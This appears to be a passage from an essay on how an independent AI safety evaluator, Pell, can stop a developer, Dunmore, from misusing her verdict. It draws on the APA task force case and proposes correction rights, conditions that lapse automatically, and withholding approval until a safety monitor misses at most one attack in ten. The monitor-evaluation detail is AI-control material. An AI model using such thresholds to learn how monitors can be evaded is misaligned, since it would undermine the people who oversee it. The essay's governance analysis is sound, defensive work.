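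A right to correct misuse deals directly with the sales staff's claim about independent experts. Dunmore should have to show Pell any public statement that mentions her work, and she should be free to answer it at once, even if the rest of her report is confidential. This would place almost no burden on an honest client. In a confidential meeting, the psychologists on the APA's task force objected to the vague rules, but the public first heard from the association, which said the boundaries were strict.

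Pell can also turn the limits in her verdict, such as a maximum of a million customers, into conditions on how Dunmore uses the verdict. These conditions reduce her contribution to a riskier release only if she can find out when Dunmore breaks them. Otherwise, they would mainly be evidence that she had foreseen the misuse. She should therefore require Dunmore to notify her of any new version or larger launch, and make her approval lapse automatically when either happens.

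An adviser's stated point of withdrawal works only if she still has something to withhold when she reaches it. Wessells had a promise and a rough timetable, but he had already given his approval, so his resignation could not stop the APA from citing it. Pell could agree with Dunmore that she will give no approval until the monitor misses at most one attack in ten. They could also agree that if Dunmore releases the model before then, she will stop work and say so publicly. If she had to leave quietly, Dunmore could keep telling hospitals that independent experts had tested its safeguards.
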